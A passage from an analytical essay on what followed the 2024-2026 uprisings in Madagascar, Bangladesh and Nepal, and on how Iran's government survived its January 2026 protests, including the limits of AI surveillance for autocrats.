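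CAPSAT, an army unit that manages personnel and supplies, took the decisive step. On the morning of 11 October its commander, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, urged soldiers, gendarmes and police in a widely shared online video not to take pay for shooting "our friends, our brothers, our sisters". That afternoon, according to allAfrica's *Un an après, le basculement du 11 octobre 2025* (2026), he and his men left their barracks in two armoured vehicles and opened the way to the capital's main square, which gendarmes had been blocking. Drivers honked and people brought out flags.

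The rest of the security forces quickly followed CAPSAT's lead. CAPSAT named a new head of the armed forces, whom the minister accepted. Rajoelina left on a French military aircraft on 12 October, and parliament voted to remove him two days later. The army then announced that it was taking power, and on 17 October Randrianirina took the oath as "President of the Refoundation of the Republic". *Madagascar military leader to become transitional president* (Camino Gonzalez, 2025) reports that Randrianirina justified the takeover by saying the country was on the brink of collapse. He promised elections within 18 to 24 months.

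Kingma Neu's comparison of Mali and Bangladesh suggested that an army that defects as a whole is better placed to take charge than a divided one. Madagascar fits this only loosely, because a single unit, CAPSAT, began the defection. But the other forces joined so quickly that the army wasn't divided for long enough to give civilians an opening. CAPSAT had also mutinied in 2009, after an earlier round of street protests, and brought to power Rajoelina, the president it helped remove in 2025.

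### The colonel's first year

Colonel Randrianirina's first prime minister was a businessman, Herintsalama Rajaonarivelo. People Daily's *Madagascar's military leader dissolves govt in a surprise move* (2026) reports that the Gen Z movement rejected the appointment because Randrianirina had consulted nobody and Rajaonarivelo had links with the old government. In early March 2026, groups calling themselves Gen Z and Gen Y gave Randrianirina 72 hours to resign. On 9 March he dismissed the prime minister and cabinet instead. Arab News' *Madagascar's leader fires prime minister, cabinet* (2026) quotes the presidency as saying this was in line with the constitution.

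Six days later the colonel appointed Mamitiana Rajaonarison prime minister. Rajaonarison had led the agency that investigates money laundering, according to *Madagascar anti-corruption chief appointed as new PM* (Crellin, 2026). The two men made every candidate for minister take a lie-detector test. Radar Africa's *Madagascar's interim leader forms government excluding Gen Z members* reports that the new cabinet kept 17 ministers in their posts, including those for the interior, the economy and justice, and contained no Gen Z activists.

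The date of the promised election has become less certain. In May 2026 the electoral commission proposed a constitutional referendum in June 2027 and a presidential vote that October, which would just about have met the colonel's deadline. allAfrica's *Le pouvoir annonce de prochaines élections en juillet 2027* (2026) reports that in August the government announced a first vote in July 2027, on the constitutional framework, and a presidential election by the end of the year. Gen Z activists called the calendar vague. Within days, according to allAfrica's *Le chef de l'État apporte des précisions* (2026), the colonel said he had not fixed a date and that July was only when the commission should be ready.

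On 4 November the constitutional court backed holding the referendum first. But the national consultation meant to prepare the new constitution is running late, and its final phase will not begin until March 2027, according to allAfrica's *Le chef de l'État fait le point sur la concertation nationale* (2026). One participant in a November meeting complained of still having no clear agenda. The draft 2027 budget includes money for both votes, but The Rio Times' *Madagascar May Hold Only One Vote in 2027* (2026) reports that the government now treats the referendum as its main vote of the year and that a presidential election in 2027 looks harder.

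The young protesters have a small role in this process. *A Year After Madagascar's Gen Z Protests and Rajoelina's Ouster* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that one activist's group sits on committees for the national consultation, but the activist says the movement's basic demands remain unmet. Most of Rajoelina's members of parliament have switched their support to the military. On the first anniversary of the uprising, officials unveiled a memorial to the dead, while young people called for the struggle to continue, according to *Les autorités commémorent la révolte populaire de 2025* (allAfrica, 2026).

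Repression has also increased. In *Un an après le coup d'État militaire* (November 2026), Amnesty International's wa Nciko wrote that the government had used the law against its critics, treated association as a criminal conspiracy and sought powers for mass surveillance of dissent online. Amnesty counts at least 20 political detainees, according to allAfrica's *Au moins 20 détenus politiques après un an de Refondation* (2026). The army has also grown stronger. Investigators cited in allAfrica's *Madagascar Marks Uprising Anniversary as Russian Influence Grows* (2026) found that Russia had sent trainers and donated helicopters, tanks, drones and rifles.

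Madagascar is for now a case of capture, as defined earlier, because an officer whom the protesters did not choose holds power and citizens have no way to remove him. A free presidential election would change that. Sudan is a clearer case, because Bashir's former generals restored autocracy in 2021 and two armies have since fought for control of the country.

### Would better organisation have been enough?

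Chenoweth and Cebul (2026) argue in *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* that decentralised, leaderless organising helps protests spread but makes bargaining and the transition afterwards harder. Madagascar is a good example. An activist involved from the first hours told reporters that the movement broke up the day CAPSAT changed sides, when everyone claimed to be the real Gen Z. The resulting "leadership war" brought back the old politicians, and the activist now regrets not seeking posts from which to influence the transition.

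Organisation evidently helps protesters somewhat when soldiers take power. Sudan's protesters told General Ibn Auf to go and he went within a day, whereas Malagasy activists gave their colonel 72 hours and he is still president. The sit-in outside the Sudanese army's headquarters probably explains much of the difference, though Ibn Auf was also so close to Bashir that his fellow officers had their own reasons to drop him. Organisation then helped Sudan's movement survive a massacre and win a share of government for 26 months, and nobody in Madagascar has won anything comparable.

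But the SPA and the committees commanded no soldiers. Their strikes and marches could make it harder for the generals to rule, but could not physically stop them from arresting the prime minister. The SPA did split, and its coalition was better at running protests than a ministry, so poor organisation probably contributed to the defeat. However, if every defeat counts as proof of poor organisation, that explanation can never be proved wrong. Tunisia's labour union was also divided at times and had no soldiers, and its 2013 bargain worked partly because the army there was small and had never governed. Sudan's army had companies, foreign backers and decades of experience in power.

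Two cases are too few to separate these influences. Sudan had civil wars and a second army, and Madagascar had neither, so Sudan's outcome might have been even worse with a weaker movement. Sudan does show, however, that good organisation is not enough on its own.

### Why soldiers who side with a crowd may keep power

As in Egypt, officers can refuse to fire on protesters without wanting democracy, and the army keeps its weapons, ranks and income when the ruler goes. With the presidency empty, the army is often the only body that can enforce a decision across the country the next morning, and the crowd has just been cheering it. An uprising that wins through military defection therefore puts its result at risk by the same step. (It also needs armed people who are able to refuse, which automated forces may not be.)

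After a ruler falls, the soldiers' advantage over the protesters grows with time. The crowd is usually strongest on the day of the fall, because people who stay in the street lose wages and sometimes their lives, while soldiers still draw a salary. A general may sincerely promise elections, but protesters have to decide whether to go home before they know whether he will keep his word. Political scientists call this a commitment problem: people have little reason to trust a promise if the person making it will later have both a motive and the power to break it. Sudan's protesters recognised the danger and stayed on the streets for months after Bashir's arrest. They obtained a written agreement, but the generals still had the power to break it.

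Officers' motive to keep power can also grow during the transition, because each inquiry into past killings and each attempt to audit an army company gives them more reason to fear civilian rule. An amnesty might make them more willing to give up power, but it would deny justice to the families of the dead, whose demands helped keep the movement together. It might not work anyway, because officers could doubt that a later civilian government would honour it.

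Some armies do hand power to civilians, and Sudan's once did. After the uprising of 1985, General Abdel Rahman Swar al-Dahab removed Nimeiri, set up a military council alongside a civilian cabinet and promised elections within a year. Sudan held them in April 1986, and he handed power to the elected government without seeking office himself. Professional unions had led that uprising too, which may be why the organisers of 2019 thought it worth appealing to the army again. The officers of 1985 had much less to lose than those of 2019, because their business interests were much smaller and they had no RSF to compete with. The elected government lasted three years before Bashir, then a brigadier, overthrew it.

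Madagascar's own precedent is less encouraging. When CAPSAT's mutiny brought Rajoelina to power in 2009, he promised elections within 24 months, but the presidential election was not held until late 2013. He tried to stand in it after promising not to, and an electoral court removed him from the list of candidates. In October 2026 it was still unclear whether Randrianirina would stand in the next presidential election, according to Newsmada's *Candidature du colonel Randrianirina* (2026).

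## Bangladesh and Nepal: who won the elections after the uprisings

Soldiers also played a decisive part in bringing down the governments of Bangladesh and Nepal, but in both countries they let civilians take over, and elections followed. Bangladesh's students forced out a prime minister who had ruled for fifteen years, and their party then won six seats in the new parliament. Nepal's protesters had no party of their own, but six months later voters threw out most of the politicians the protesters had marched against and gave almost two-thirds of the seats to a party led into the election by a former rapper.

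### How Bangladesh's students named a government

In June 2024 Bangladeshi students began protesting against a quota system for government jobs. According to *How do the Global South Diasporas Mobilize for Transnational Political Change?* (2026), the system reserved more than 56% of these jobs for particular groups, including 30% for the children and grandchildren of people who fought for independence from Pakistan in 1971. Critics saw the 30% as a reward for families loyal to Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina's party, the Awami League, which had led the independence movement. On 14 July Hasina asked whether the jobs should go instead to the descendants of "razakars", a word for people who collaborated with Pakistan. Students took this as an insult, and the protests grew.

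The government responded with curfews, mass arrests and gunfire. On 18 July it shut off the internet nationwide, restoring broadband after about five days and mobile data after about ten. On 21 July the Supreme Court cut the reserved share to 7%, which gave the students most of what they had first asked for. But by then so many people had died that the organisers, a network called Students Against Discrimination, wanted justice for the killings, and soon they also wanted Hasina to resign. United Nations investigators later estimated that as many as 1,400 people may have died between 1 July and 15 August, most of them shot by the security forces. Khilji (2026) argues in *Gen Z Protests Across Asia Offer a Delicate but Renewed Democratic Order* that the repression sped up the government's collapse.

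On the night of 4 August the army chief, General Waker-uz-Zaman, and his officers decided that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce the curfew. The next day enormous crowds marched on Hasina's residence, and she fled to India. The general announced that an interim government would take over. The students rejected a military-run government and asked for Muhammad Yunus, an economist who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work on small loans to the poor. The army and the president agreed after talks with the students, and student leaders joined Yunus's cabinet.

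Bangladesh's officers had several reasons to give way that Madagascar's colonel did not have. The students named a successor within a day, while the crowds were still out, so the army had someone to hand the job to. The army had also backed an unelected government in 2007 and 2008 that arrested the leaders of both main parties and then had to let them compete for power again. The army also earns money and prestige from UN peacekeeping. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, later said his office had warned the army that it could lose that role if it joined the crackdown, but the army said it knew of no such warning.

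### Six seats for the students' party

Yunus governed for eighteen months. His government and most parties adopted the July Charter, a programme of constitutional reform, in October 2025. IANS's *Bangladesh* (2026), a news agency report summarising an article in *The Diplomat*, lists its main promises: a ten-year limit on any prime minister's time in office, an independent judiciary and election commission, protection of human rights, and a new 100-member upper house. These were meant to make it harder for another leader to do what Hasina had done.

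The interim government also banned the Awami League's activities under an anti-terrorism law, so the party could not stand in the next election. The party had won the previous four, though its main rivals boycotted the last of them. A tribunal sentenced Hasina to death in her absence for the killings.

Bangladeshis voted on 12 February 2026. The Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP), the Awami League's old rival, won 209 of the 300 directly elected seats with just under 50% of the vote. Jamaat-e-Islami, an Islamist party, came second with 68 seats and about 32%. The National Citizen Party (NCP), which leaders of the uprising had founded a year earlier, won six seats and 3%. Tarique Rahman, the BNP's leader and the son of a former president and a former prime minister, became prime minister. In a referendum on the same day, nearly 69% of voters approved the July Charter (Hossain 2026, *Who has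 the mandate to change Bangladesh’s Constitution*).

The NCP's 3% of the national vote makes it look weaker than it was. As a junior partner in an alliance led by Jamaat, it stood in only 30 constituencies, about a tenth of the total. If turnout in those constituencies was typical, it won around 30% of the vote there. Some of those voters were Jamaat supporters, so the NCP's own support is hard to measure. But its national share was probably low because it couldn't compete in most of the country, rather than because nearly everybody rejected it.

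### Two days in Kathmandu

Nepal was already a democracy, although a frustrating one. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts 27 prime ministers between 1990 and September 2025. In June 2024 the two largest parties, the Nepali Congress and the communist UML, agreed that their leaders would take turns as prime minister, according to Onlinekhabar's *How the Gen Z uprising changed Nepal’s political course* (2026). Both men had already held the post several times. Voters could change how many seats each party had, but the same few people kept returning to office.

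In the summer of 2025, young Nepalis shared videos of politicians' children showing off their wealth, under tags such as #NepoKid. On 4 September the government of K.P. Sharma Oli, the UML's leader, suspended 26 social media platforms that had not registered with the authorities. It said it was enforcing the rules, but many people thought it wanted to silence them. The group Hami Nepal helped to organise a protest in Kathmandu on 8 September. Tuladhar and Singh (2026), in *Nepal’s youth revolt, a year later*, spoke to participants who remembered music, people handing out water bottles and requests not to drop litter. Then police outside parliament opened fire, and 19 people died that day.

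On 9 September far angrier crowds burned parliament, the Supreme Court, the main government complex, hotels and media offices. Oli resigned, and an army helicopter took him to safety. CIVICUS Monitor, which tracks civic freedoms worldwide, describes in *Nepal* (2026) the leaked findings of an official inquiry that counted 76 deaths. Police gunfire killed 42 people, mobs killed three police officers, and the rest died during the looting. *Who inherits the Gen Z uprisings?* (Dhar, 2026) gives a toll of at least 77.

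### Choosing a prime minister on Discord

With the government gone and soldiers patrolling the capital, army chiefs met the young organisers and asked them to propose a successor, according to CryptoRank, citing the *South China Morning Post*. The organisers took the question to Discord, a chat platform built for gamers, where Hami Nepal ran a server (a group with its own text and voice channels) called Youth Against Corruption. Tech Policy Press reports that the server had 154,300 members in many countries.

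The process combined a long spoken debate with repeated polls. A participant told BOOM, an Indian fact-checking outlet, that anyone who raised a virtual hand got a chance to speak, and estimated the audience at 30,000 to 35,000. Al Jazeera's *‘More egalitarian’* gives a figure of more than 10,000, plus about 6,000 who watched on YouTube because they could not get into the channel. The organisers took hard questions and tried to contact possible candidates during the debate. Nepali ICT lists the five options in the poll: Sushila Karki, a former chief justice; Harka Sampang, a social activist; Sagar Dhakal, a youth leader; Mahabir Pun, a social entrepreneur; and "Random Nepali", an anonymous influencer.

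Karki won with about half the vote. Reports of the total number of votes cast range from 7,113 to 7,713. Tech Policy Press puts it at 7,586, about 5% of the server's members. So roughly 3,800 people chose Karki, in a country of about 30 million.

The moderators closed the poll once Karki passed 50%, according to CryptoRank. Stopping at that point is a poor test for a majority, because a candidate's share fluctuates as votes come in, and someone whose real support is slightly under half may still pass 50% at some point. Karki was clearly ahead of the other four candidates when voting stopped, but the organisers had not shown that most members wanted her. Some participants also complained that there were too few votes and moderators.

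The more serious problem was who could take part. Anyone without a smartphone, a good connection or a Discord account could not vote, which must have excluded many older, poorer and rural Nepalis. People who tried to join and failed could watch on YouTube but not speak. Nepalis abroad could vote, but because a Discord account requires no proof of citizenship or identity, foreigners could vote too, and anyone with several accounts could vote more than once.

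The poll had no legal force. Elcano Royal Institute's *Nepal elects its first female prime minister on Discord* reports that military leaders and the president, Ram Chandra Poudel, accepted the result as a legitimate way out of the crisis. Poudel swore Karki in on 12 September by what the Carnegie Endowment calls "extra-constitutional means", because under the constitution the prime minister was expected to be a member of parliament. Parliament was then dissolved and an election called for 5 March.

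The poll was very weak as an election, but it worked better as a way of bargaining. Egypt's young organisers in 2011 had nobody who could speak for the crowd, and Madagascar's quarrelled over who the real Gen Z was. Nepal's could give the generals one name within days, that of a retired judge with no party and a reputation for fighting corruption. Her task was limited to holding an election, which she did on time. But the generals could have ignored a poll of a few thousand people, so the outcome still depended on their consent. AI tools might let far more people take part in such a decision, but they would not have removed the need for the generals' consent.

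### A new party wins in Nepal

The Rastriya Swatantra Party (RSP) won 182 of the 275 seats on 5 March 2026, two short of a two-thirds majority. The Nepali Congress fell to 38 seats and the UML to 25. Sampang, one of the losing options on Discord, led a small new party to seven seats. The result surprised even the RSP's leaders, whose vice-chair had predicted 155 seats.

Rabi Lamichhane, a television presenter, founded the RSP in 2022, and it was already in parliament when the uprising began. It then made a deal with Balendra Shah, a structural engineer and rapper who was popular with the protesters. Shah had been elected mayor of Kathmandu as an independent in 2022. He became the party's candidate for prime minister, while Lamichhane remained its chair. Shah ran against Oli in Oli's own constituency and, according to Khilji, won nearly four times as many votes. He became prime minister on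 27 March, aged about 35. Sudan Gurung, the founder of Hami Nepal, became home minister, in charge of the police.

### Why the elections turned out differently

| | Bangladesh | Nepal |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the government's fall to the election | 18 months | 6 months |
| Winner | BNP, founded in 1978 | RSP, founded in 2022 |
| Winner's seats | 209 of 300 | 182 of 275 |
| Fallen prime minister's party | Could not stand | 25 seats |
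| Voting system | One winner per constituency | 165 constituency seats, 110 shared out by national vote |

The Asia Research Institute's *Why “Gen Z” Protests Played Out Differently in Bangladesh and Nepal* (2026) attributes the difference mainly to institutions and party organisation. Bangladesh's established parties had local networks and electoral experience that the NCP lacked. In Nepal, the RSP already had an organisation and voters still trusted elections to settle political conflict, so protesters could express their anger by voting.

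This is persuasive about the NCP, which had less than a year to find candidates and local organisers. But Nepal's old parties also had village networks, built up over decades, and they still lost. The two countries' old parties differed in how much blame they carried. The BNP had been out of power since 2006, and Hasina's government had jailed many of its leaders, so a vote for it was also a vote against the old government. Nepal's three main parties had all taken turns in office, so anger at the government hurt all of them. A strong local network probably helps a party when voters dislike another party more.

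Both countries' voting systems enlarged the leading party's victory but did not decide which party led. In Bangladesh, the BNP won 70% of the seats with half the votes. With the same votes, full proportional representation would have given the students about nine seats instead of six. Nepal's system, which shares out 110 seats in proportion to votes, usually prevents a single party from winning a majority, but the RSP won so many constituencies that it got one.

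But Bangladesh's electoral system did affect the students' choices. Only the top candidate wins each seat, so a small party has good reason to ally with a larger one to avoid splitting the vote. The NCP allied with Jamaat, which had opposed independence in 1971 and whose policies many people thought were bad for women. Khilji reports that several student leaders resigned from the NCP over the alliance, and thinks the alliance probably hurt the party. But it may also have brought in most of the votes that won the NCP its six seats. If the NCP had stood alone, it would have been truer to the coalition of July 2024 but could easily have won no seats.

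Nepal's newcomers avoided this dilemma because a suitable party and a well-known candidate already existed. Shah had run a city, so voters could judge his record. Voting soon after the uprising may also have helped them. In Bangladesh, student leaders had shared responsibility for an interim government for much of the eighteen months before the vote, while people grew unhappy about crime and prices.

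Dhar is more pessimistic about both elections. He argues that after almost every recent youth revolt "someone else took the prize", and describes the BNP as part of the order that the uprising set out to end. Few of the protesters now hold power, but the BNP and the RSP both won elections. This is capture only if voters cannot remove them later, and how the two governments act matters more than who leads them.

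### The BNP and the charter

Hasina's critics wanted limits on whoever came next, and the BNP's record on this is disappointing so far. IANS reports that after the election, BNP members declined to be sworn in to the Constitution Reform Council, which was supposed to carry out the referendum result. Jamaat and the NCP regard this as a refusal to obey the voters. But in The Daily Star's *Opposition misleading people over July Charter* (2026), the BNP's secretary general promises to carry out every agreed provision of the charter. A minister repeated the pledge on the second anniversary of Hasina's fall, according to BSS's *Govt to implement July Charter in spirit of July Uprising* (2026).

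The word "agreed" matters because the BNP had formally objected to parts of the charter before signing it. One was a plan to fill the upper house according to each party's share of the national vote. Based on the February results, this would give the BNP about half of the upper house, compared with roughly 70% if seats were allocated in proportion to those in the lower house. Chatham House's *South Asia’s Gen Z revolutions now face difficult realities* (2026) reports concern that the party will carry out only the reforms that do not reduce its power.

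By November 2026 the government and the opposition still disagreed about who should amend the constitution. Hossain reports that the government wants parliament to do it under the ordinary procedure, for which the BNP has enough seats, and that the home minister has warned that the government cannot wait for the opposition indefinitely. A BNP member of the committee drafting the amendments says the government does not want to act alone. The opposition says it will campaign in parliament and on the streets. The BNP, with two-thirds of the seats, is deciding how far to limit its own power, although it did not write the proposals and an organised opposition is watching it.

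Accountability for the killings is also incomplete. The tribunal has convicted Hasina, but she remains in India. The ban on the Awami League punishes ordinary members and voters along with those who ordered the shootings. Chatham House expects that some form of the party will eventually have to return for the country to escape its cycle of revenge. The press has also been attacked. In December 2025, under Yunus, mobs set fire to the Dhaka offices of two leading newspapers, including *The Daily Star*.

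Bangladesh has still made a democratic transition by the three tests, though an imperfect one. Two opposition parties won 68 and six seats in a real contest, and the army returned to barracks after the vote. The largest flaw is that one major party could not compete. Whether voters can remove the BNP will remain uncertain until they try.

### Nepal under Balendra Shah

Police arrested Oli and the former home minister the day after Shah took office, on the recommendation of the official inquiry into the September killings. In May the National Human Rights Commission recommended banning Oli from politics for five years and investigating 17 of the RSP's own members of parliament, including Lamichhane, over the protests and the violence. The government has shown more interest in Oli and the former home minister than in the RSP members. The Kathmandu Post's *Two days of Gen Z uprising, two versions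 of what happened* (2026) describes an old guard that talks about the arson of 9 September and a government that talks about the shootings of 8 September, with neither fully pursuing justice for both. Injured protesters and bereaved families complain that promised medical care and jobs have not arrived, according to the same newspaper's *Gen Z uprising reshaped Nepal’s politics* (2026).

In *‘It feels like mass silencing’*, Koirala (2026) reports that Shah had not held a press conference or given the national media an interview since becoming mayor in 2022, and that he announces policies through his personal social media accounts. In April his office told public bodies to advertise only in state-owned media, which cuts off income that private outlets badly need. Koirala also describes an editor who dropped an article critical of Shah because a colleague feared what the government and its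 online supporters would do, although no official had asked for it to be dropped.

Police have also arrested critics. In April they held a YouTuber for insulting Shah and arrested four young people who were demanding the resignation of Gurung, the home minister, who had helped organise protests a few months earlier. On 30 October plainclothes officers entered newsrooms in Kathmandu and detained three journalists for several hours. Karki reports in *Nepal detains journalists to warn rest of free press* that the prime minister's office denied involvement, while the police said they had acted on the office's orders. Police sources quoted in The Kathmandu Post's *Who ordered the police crackdown on journalists?* (2026) traced the operation to talks between senior officials in Shah's secretariat and the home ministry.

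Only part of the pressure comes from Shah. Many of the cases that CIVICUS Monitor lists involve courts, local politicians or unknown callers, and some of the prosecutions began before he took office. But the government has added to the pressure when it could have reduced it.

### A check on power, or a new concentration of it?

Shah's critics think he is removing obstacles. In its first eight months, his government issued 13 ordinances, which are temporary laws made without a vote in parliament, and recommended two more, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Balendra Shah administration goes fast with ordinances* (2026). A government with nearly two-thirds of the lower house should rarely need them. In the autumn the government removed the police chief, and the newspaper's *Panic in bureaucracy, police and judiciary amid abrupt dismissals, political pressure* (2026) reports that purges have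 unsettled civil servants and talk of impeachment has unsettled top judges. The police, civil service and courts are among the pillars of support described earlier, and officials who fear dismissal are less likely to refuse an improper order. Of the RSP's 182 members of parliament, 169 are new to the job, and many probably owe their seats to Shah's popularity.

The government defends itself by saying that it is reforming the state quickly, as it promised. This defence deserves some weight, because Nepalis had grown tired of coalitions that did little, and some of the officials who now complain served the system that voters rejected. Dulal, one of the protesters Tuladhar and Singh interviewed, thought it was too early to judge. But the need for quick reform does not explain why journalists spent an afternoon in custody.

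Nepal's checks have also worked several times. The detained journalists were free by the evening, after politicians from across the spectrum, including the RSP's own spokesperson, condemned the detentions. Gurung stepped down for nearly two months over questions about his finances, though the government formed the committee that cleared him. Lamichhane claims a right to intervene in the government, which makes him a rival to Shah within the party, and *Who is the real prime minister?* (2026), a column in The Kathmandu Post, treats who is in charge as an open question. In late November the Nepali Congress demanded that the government withdraw its ordinances and call parliament into session. Changing the constitution would require two-thirds of both houses, and the old parties still hold most of the upper house because provincial and local politicians choose its members.

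Tunisia's Kais Saied, another popular outsider, shows why such checks may not last. He suspended parliament nearly two years after taking office. Shah has done nothing comparable. Unlike Saied, he has a party with other ambitious people in it, and parliament can still remove him. But he has been in office for just over eight months.

On the evidence up to early December 2026, the uprising and the election did check power in Nepal. They removed a small group of leaders who had taken turns in the highest office, and Nepalis can still remove their successors. The danger is that Shah uses his large majority to weaken the courts, the police and the press before the next vote. It would be strong evidence of this if his government impeached judges who rule against it or arrested the leader of the Nepali Congress. People feared such an arrest in early November, according to avnews' *बालेन सरकार*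 (2026). The local elections due in 2027 should give voters their first chance to judge him.

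## Iran, 2022 to 2026: a government that survived, and what AI surveillance did for it

The uprisings in Egypt, Tunisia, Sudan, Madagascar, Bangladesh and Nepal brought down governments, but Iran's did not, even though millions of people joined it in January 2026. The Iranian government had spent about three years using cameras and apps to police ordinary citizens, so Iran is a useful test of how much AI surveillance helps a ruler. Surveillance seems to have helped far less than forces willing to fire on crowds, but evidence from China suggests that it can still hold down smaller protests.

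### Cameras and apps after 2022

In September 2022 Iran's morality police arrested Mahsa Amini, a 22-year-old Kurdish woman, for allegedly breaking hijab rules. She died in custody, and protests spread across the country under the slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom". Security forces put down the protests over the following months. The UN's independent fact-finding mission on Iran later found that the authorities had committed crimes against humanity in doing so. By early 2026 the government had executed 12 men in connection with the protests, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026).

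Many women stopped covering their hair anyway, and arresting them one by one risked setting off more protests, so the government turned to technology. It installed street cameras that used AI to detect women without the hijab (Anastasopoulos and Lian, *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, 2026). With a phone app called Nazer, police and approved members of the public could report a car's licence plate if a woman inside was bareheaded, and the owner would get a text message threatening to impound the car. Global Issues' *Iran protests* (2025) reports that UN investigators condemned this kind of app-based repression in March 2025. Women still went out uncovered, so the risk of being identified evidently did not frighten them all into obeying.

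Other digital measures needed no AI. After Israel's airstrikes in June 2025, the authorities deactivated the SIM cards of journalists and human rights defenders who had criticised the government. This required only a list of names and a compliant phone company, and it also cut the critics off from banking and other services. To get their numbers back, they had to delete posts, publish praise of the government or close their accounts. A law passed that October made it a crime to use unlicensed satellite internet such as Starlink, and anyone the courts considered an "enemy agent" could be sentenced to death.

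### January 2026

New protests began on 28 December 2025 after a sudden collapse of the currency, according to UN News' *Fact-finding mission urges Iran to end protest violence and restore internet* (2026). They soon spread to all 31 provinces, and the protesters' demands shifted from prices to a different system of government. President Masoud Pezeshkian at first called for dialogue. On 3 January the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said that protest was justified but that rioters should "be put in their place".

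On the evening of 8 January the government cut off the internet, mobile phones and landlines. Millions of people took to the streets, and according to reports that the UN mission found credible, the killing increased sharply soon after the shutdown. The next day the National Security Council reportedly ordered the security forces to crack down "without any restraint". Witnesses in Tehran and the nearby cities of Karaj and Fardis saw the forces fire rifles, shotguns and heavy machine guns at crowds. One Tehran hospital reportedly took in more than 200 injured people in an hour. Some protesters burned vehicles and wrecked a mosque. By mid-January the streets were mostly quiet.

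Estimates of the death toll differ by a factor of more than ten:

| Source of the estimate | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Iranian government, January 2026 | 3,117 |
| Human rights organisation cited by the UN mission | over 7,000 |
| Anastasopoulos and Lian | possibly over 30,000 |
| Iran International, an opposition broadcaster | about 36,500 |

The official figure is probably too low. The government refused to let the UN mission into the country, and witnesses said officials withheld bodies until families agreed to say that "terrorists" had killed their relatives. The highest figures are hard to check, partly because the shutdown kept people from documenting what they saw. In September 2026 the mission concluded that security forces had killed people "on a massive scale in all provinces", including at least 221 children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight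 of civilians* (2026). Even the official count is more than double the estimate of up to 1,400 deaths in Bangladesh in 2024.

### The death of a ruler

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, and their airstrikes killed Khamenei. President Trump said the war would pave the way for Iranians to rise up, but months of fighting failed to dislodge the clerical leadership, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran war leaves Islamic republic intact and opponents divided* (2026). People sheltering from airstrikes cannot easily march in protest. The bombing also killed civilians, including about 120 children at a school in Minab. *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that UN investigators believe the United States carried out that strike.

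Khamenei's son Mojtaba became supreme leader a week after his father's death. He had still not appeared in public by July, when *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) described his whereabouts as a mystery. The system managed without a visible leader. By late August it had come together around a hard core of generals and clerics determined to prevent unrest, according to *6 months on, Iran’s leaders are defying the US* (Arab News, 2026). Sharp's theory of power would predict that the government would survive, because the bombs killed the elder Khamenei but left in place the people whose cooperation kept it going.

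The state has continued to punish protesters. A human rights organisation estimated that the authorities had arrested more than 50,000 people by mid-February, and the UN mission reported in September that the state had executed at least 29 men over the protests, five of them in public. More than 70 people were still at risk of execution. Severe internet restrictions lasted until late May.

Protests started again in mid-November 2026. Shahrokhi (2026), in *Iran News in Brief*, writes that the authorities are expanding neighbourhood security operations because they fear another uprising. Shahrokhi writes for an exiled opposition group that wants to overthrow the government, so this account of the government's motives needs some caution. But it fits the June finding by Hafezi and McDowall (2026), in *With war likely over, Iranian rulers must face demands*, that hardliners were confident they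 could stop any dissent by force.

### Guns, loyalty, the shutdown and the cameras

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that the government survived January "not through technological control but through extreme violence". The order of events supports them. The cameras had been up for years, but crowds still formed in every province. They went home within days once the security forces began shooting on a large scale.

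But violence on this scale requires people willing to carry it out. The forces deployed on 8 January included special police units, the Basij militia and the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which Iran's clerical rulers set up after the 1979 revolution to protect the new system. The IRGC is separate from the regular army, and its commanders control large businesses and would have had much to lose under another government. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that foreign Shia militias took part. Such fighters have no neighbours or relatives in the crowd, much like the army units that Burma and China brought in from outside in the 1980s. Bangladesh's army refused to go on after hundreds of deaths, but no large part of Iran's forces stood aside after thousands. This difference probably affected the outcome more than any technology did.

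The protesters' violence may have helped keep the security forces united, because men who think the crowd might kill them have less reason to join it. The organisation that counted over 7,000 dead listed at least 200 members of the security forces among them, but the great majority of the dead were protesters.

The shutdown's contribution is harder to judge. Egypt, Sudan and Bangladesh also cut off the internet, and in all three the protests outlasted the blackout or even grew during it, so a shutdown is rarely enough by itself. But Iran's was unusually thorough and coincided with a massacre. People who had seen shooting on their own street could not find out whether crowds elsewhere were still protesting. In terms of Granovetter's threshold model, they had little reason to expect enough others to come out the next night. The shutdown also hid the killing from the rest of the country and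 from abroad. It probably made the violence more effective, but it could not have replaced the violence.

AI surveillance could have been most useful after the uprising. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at confirming who someone is when the state already has a suspect. The state could treat the thousands of people filmed in the street as suspects. We don't know how many of the 50,000 arrests depended on facial recognition. If many did, the technology helped the government punish people for the uprising and may discourage another, but it did not save the government in January.

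### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian also argue more generally that AI cannot give rulers reliable control over a whole population by predicting who will cause trouble. Any such system works with probabilities, so someone must choose a threshold above which it labels a person a risk. A low threshold catches more real opponents but also flags more innocent people, who then have a grievance and have learned that obedience does not keep them safe. Raising it spares some of those people but misses more real opponents. They call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma, and they argue that better engineering will not remove it.

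Their main reason is that active dissidents are rare. Suppose a government scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, with a system that classifies 99% of people correctly, whether they are threats or not. It will catch about ten threats. It will also misclassify 1% of the other 999,990 people, which is about 10,000. Roughly one flagged person in a thousand is a real threat, and the police must either investigate all 10,000 or ignore the system they have paid for. In general, if $p$ is the share of people who are real threats and $a$ is the accuracy, the share of flags that are correct is

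$$\frac{ap}{ap + (1-a)(1-p)}.$$

Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. It is true that computing power cannot make dissidents more common. But the number of false alarms also depends on the accuracy, and falls in proportion to the error rate:

| Accuracy | Innocent people flagged, per million | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
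| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 9% |
| 99.999% | 10 | 50% |

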